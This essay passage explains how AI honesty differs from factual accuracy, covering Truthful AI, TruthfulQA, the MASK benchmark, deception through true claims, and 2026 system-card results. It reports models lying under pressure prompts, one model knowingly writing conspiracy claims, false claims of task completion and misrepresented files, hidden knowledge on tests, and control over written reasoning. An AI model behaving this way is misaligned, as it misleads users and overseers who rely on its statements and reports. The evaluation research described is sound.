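Even a score that no model could raise by padding, guessing or refusing would compare an answer only with the facts. Two people who repeat the same false rumour would get the same score, even if one believes it and the other knows it is false and is lying. The difference between being mistaken and lying matters to a developer because a search engine can correct a model's mistakes but won't stop it from stating things it has reason to think are false.

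### Accuracy, truthfulness and honesty

An answer is accurate if what it says is true. Truthfulness and honesty belong to the speaker. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards that AI systems should meet, define three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement S:

- **Truthful:** if the system states S, then S is true.
- **Undeluded:** if the system believes S, then S is true.
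- **Honest:** if the system states S, then it believes S.

A system that is honest and undeluded must also be truthful, but truth and honesty can come apart in a single statement. Suppose that it is in fact hot:

| The model believes | The model states | Is the statement true? | Is it honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is hot | it is hot | yes | yes |
| it is hot | it is cold | no | no |
| it is cold | it is cold | no | yes |
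| it is cold | it is hot | yes | no |

Every measure of truthlikeness has two inputs, a statement and the actual world. "It is cold" therefore gets the same score whether the model is lying or mistaken, and no choice of penalty weight or basic questions can change that. If the measure gives credit for near misses, a lie can even score better than an honest mistake. A model that knows there are 8 planets but says 9 is off by one, while a model that believes there are 20 and says so is off by twelve.

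The formulas could measure honesty if we compared answers with the model's beliefs instead of the actual world. Answer B, for example, makes 14 true claims and 2 false ones on 20 questions. One model might give this answer because it believes all 16 claims and has no view on the other four questions. Another might know all 20 answers and deliberately make two false claims. With φ = 1, the answer scores 0.6 against the facts in both cases. Compared with each model's own beliefs, the first model's answer has 16 matches and no conflicts, while the second's has 14 matches and 2 conflicts. But this comparison requires a list of the model's beliefs, which claim-counting programs don't collect.

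Evans and colleagues doubted that anyone could enforce honesty reliably. A developer could build a system too opaque for anyone to identify its beliefs. A large system might also state a falsehood without any part of it stating something that part disbelieves, as a company can when its spokesperson doesn't know what other staff know. And if training rewards both honesty and a useful falsehood, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood. They therefore proposed a standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. They also defined an AI system's lie without mentioning belief, as a false statement that has been strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth.

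### A model that always answers "No comment"

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the companion benchmark to *Truthful AI*, shows that a model can be truthful without being useful. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that answers "No comment" to every question counts as perfectly truthful.

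TruthfulQA scores informativeness separately because an answer can avoid falsehood without telling the reader anything useful. It loosely compares the truthfulness and informativeness scores to precision and recall. The best model tested in 2021, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, while another 37% were truthful but uninformative. A human participant gave truthful answers to 94% of the questions, and 87% of the participant's answers were both truthful and informative.

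"I don't know" also counts as truthful, even when the model could have given the right answer under a different prompt. Lin and colleagues made this choice because at the time nobody could systematically establish what a model knows. A model could therefore conceal its knowledge throughout the test and still get a perfect truthfulness score.

### Measuring honesty apart from accuracy

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *The MASK Benchmark* that many tests presented as measures of honesty really measure knowledge. As one example, they cite Anthropic's 2023 description of its honesty evaluations as testing whether models provide accurate and factual information. A model can improve on such a test just by learning more facts.

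MASK tries to measure what a model believes and then checks whether the model contradicts it. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three stages:

1. The model receives a pressure prompt, a realistic task in which a false statement would serve some other goal. Separately, it answers neutral questions about the same proposition three times, and yes-or-no propositions get two further indirect questions.
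2. A second language model works out which answer to the proposition each response gives. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief.
3. A program compares the answers. A conflict between the pressured statement and the belief is a lie, and a conflict between the belief and the facts is an inaccuracy.

"Belief" here means only an answer that stays consistent without pressure to lie. This avoids the question of whether models believe things as people do. The intent to deceive comes from the design of the prompts, which ask for things like press statements and grant proposals, and the program doesn't check each response for it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which also uses MASK, lists the six kinds of pressure. Some prompts ask the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, invent statistics or defend a falsehood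 it has already stated. In another group, the system prompt privately gives the model the facts and encourages a false account of them, so there is no need to ask the model what it believes.

Of the models whose rates Ren and colleagues list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the fewest examples (26.6%) and Grok 2 in the most (63%), with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to honesty, though the second correlation doesn't show that scale causes lying, since developers also train their models differently.

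The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so a model that answered every pressure prompt with "No comment" would get a perfect score on this measure too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided lying in 73.4% of cases, but no model in the comparison was openly honest in more than 46%. Claude therefore evaded the question, refused or had no consistent belief in at least 27% of cases.

Measurement error is another limit. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, the automatic verdict agreed with their labels 86.4% of the time. That is accurate enough to show that a model lies in half of the cases, but less useful for comparing models that rarely lie.

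Anthropic still reports MASK results for its new models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, reports a lower honesty rate than for any other Claude model released since Claude Mythos Preview. When a system prompt steered it to, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, it recognised that the claims were false but judged the request "low-harm".

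Whether those responses are lies depends on the audience. A conspiracy story doesn't deceive the person who asked for it, but it could deceive a user who cannot see the system prompt. MASK treats the two cases alike because it builds the intent into the prompt.

The same model's factual score hardly changed. Anthropic measured it on AA-Omniscience, a set of short questions on 41 topics that the model answers without a search engine. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, so the average is the contrast measure with φ = 1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57, slightly below Mythos 5 but within the margin of error. An auditor who looked only at this score would have missed the change in honesty.

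### Misleading answers made of true claims

MASK covers only false statements, but people can also deceive with true ones. Evans and colleagues distinguish narrow truthfulness, which means avoiding falsehoods, from broad truthfulness, which also rules out using true statements to mislead. Claim-counting scores come closer to measuring narrow truthfulness, because they check claims one at a time.

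A model can mislead by combining facts about different people. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), Chiang and Lee examine long answers in which claims that are factual on their own contradict each other when combined. Suppose a chemist and a painter are both called Maria Lund, and a model writes one biography with three facts about each. The extractor replaces every "she" with "Maria Lund", a web search finds support for all six claims, and factual precision is 1, even though no such person exists. If the question was about the chemist, and the painter's facts are false of her, the answer has three true claims and three false ones, so its contrast score with φ = 1 is 0, the same as for silence. FActScore's original method would catch this error if it checked every claim against the chemist's own Wikipedia page. Replacing one fixed page with open web search made scoring programs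 more flexible but made this error easier to miss.

Events in the wrong order cause a similar problem. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of deceptive texts that keep the individual claims correct but change the story. The developers started with summaries of television episodes and books, then had GPT-4o-mini create misleading versions and paraphrase them. If an extractor returns the same separate events from the original and misleading versions, any score based only on the verdicts for those events must rate the two equally and miss the deception, however good the checker is.

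Suppose a factory burned down and its owner then bought more insurance for another site. An account that puts the insurance first suggests arson, even though both events happened.

Truthlikeness theory can handle this if order is one of the basic questions. Let the questions be whether there was a fire, whether the owner bought insurance, and whether the fire came first. With φ = 1, the correct account scores 1, an account that gives both events but no order scores 0.67, and the reversed account scores 0.33. (The question about order arises only if both events happened, so the three aren't fully independent. This does no harm here, because all three accounts agree on the events.)

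Longer stories are harder to score by counting claims. Three events can occur in six orders, if no two happen at once. Independent yes-or-no questions always allow 2, 4, 8 or some other power of 2 possibilities, so no list of them can match the six orders exactly. If an evaluator asks about every pair of events, the claims overlap, as a birth year, a death year and an age at death do. For example, "the trial came before the election" and "the election came before the war" together imply that the trial came before the war.

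The likeness approach avoids this difficulty because it needs only a distance between worlds, such as the number of pairs of events in the wrong order. If the true order is trial, election, war, an account that puts the war first has two of the three pairs wrong, and an account that swaps the trial and the election has one wrong. Evaluators would still have to decide how much a wrong order matters compared with an invented event.

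The list of claims can also include causes and identities, as long as the extractor finds them. VeriScore's extractor processes only a few sentences at a time, so it could easily miss a relation between events on different pages. A more basic problem is that misleading texts often imply the false part without stating it. "The owner bought more insurance. The factory burned down." doesn't state which event came first, let alone that one caused the other. A measure of truthlikeness can score what readers would conclude from those sentences, but someone has to decide what they would conclude first.

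Selective answers are even harder to judge. Suppose the 20 questions about a drug cover ten benefits and ten risks, all real. An answer that lists the ten benefits and one that lists five benefits and five risks both score 0.5 on the contrast measure and have a factual precision of 1. They are equally close to the whole truth, but the first could persuade a patient to take a drug they would question after reading the second. Giving the risks more weight would make the second answer score higher, but the scores still wouldn't show whether the model that gave the first answer left out the risks deliberately.

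### Factuality and honesty in the system cards of 2026

Developers report their test results in system cards, documents published with new models. In the cards of 2026, factuality and honesty mostly have separate tests, and the factuality figures count answers, not claims:

| Models | Factuality | Honesty or deception |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | each short answer correct, incorrect or an abstention | MASK, and an automated audit of the model's behaviour |
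| GPT-6 Astra | share of answers with any error, in conversations where users had flagged one | tests named "Coding Deception" and "Broken Search Tool" |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, October update | performance in cases flagged by users | tests named "Blocker Deception" and "Broken Search Tool" |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card covers hallucinations in their own chapter and deception under alignment, and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) keeps the same division. *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a separate section on Blocker Deception. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, lists factuality with coding and computer use as an area of performance and covers alignment under another heading. Treating factuality as a capability seems right, since a model can become more factual just by knowing more.

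Anthropic groups factual errors and MASK under "Honesty and hallucinations", but reports them separately. Its automated audit covers some of what MASK leaves out. Two investigator models ran about 4,100 investigations of each Claude model. The audit rates behaviour such as leaving out facts the user would clearly find important, misrepresenting the contents of files, and claiming that a task is complete when it isn't. Mythos 5.1 did somewhat better on this audit than earlier models, mainly because it misrepresented its inputs less and made fewer false claims of completion. A single honesty score would hide the fact that Mythos 5.1 was less honest than earlier models when a system prompt asked for falsehoods, but more honest about its own work.

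### What an auditor can infer

A high factual precision score is evidence that a model makes few false claims on prompts like those in the test. If a lie has to be false, as in Evans and colleagues' definition, the score also limits how many of the claims can be lies. If 2% of a model's claims are scored as false, at most 2% can be lies, provided that the extractor and checker made no mistakes.

But that limit applies only to the prompts in the test, and a request for a biography gives a model little reason to lie. The limit doesn't carry over to a sales assistant whose instructions favour a false statement, and it doesn't cover omissions or misleading combinations of true claims. A low score is equally weak evidence of dishonesty, because a model with little knowledge can state exactly what it believes and still be wrong most of the time.

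To conclude that a model is honest, an auditor needs evidence of what it believes and of what it says when a falsehood would be useful. MASK provides both for single propositions, though the auditor should ask for the rate of evasion as well as the rate of lies. For a model that carries out tasks, logs can replace questions about belief. If the log shows that a test failed and the model reports that it passed, the model had access to the correct result. But it may have misread the log, so a pattern of false reports that make its work look better is stronger evidence of dishonesty than a single false report.

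A model's written reasoning can also help, as it helped explain the fall in Mythos 5.1's honesty rate. This reasoning is weaker evidence when the model can control what it writes there, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best at this of the models it had tested. To detect misleading omissions, Evans and colleagues suggest asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether a trusted third party would judge its earlier statement misleading. This works only if the model answers truthfully.

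Factuality scores can also catch a problem that honesty tests miss. If training led a model to give the same false answer to neutral questions as it does under pressure, MASK would record a consistent belief and no lie. The honesty rate would rise, and only a comparison with the facts would reveal the problem.
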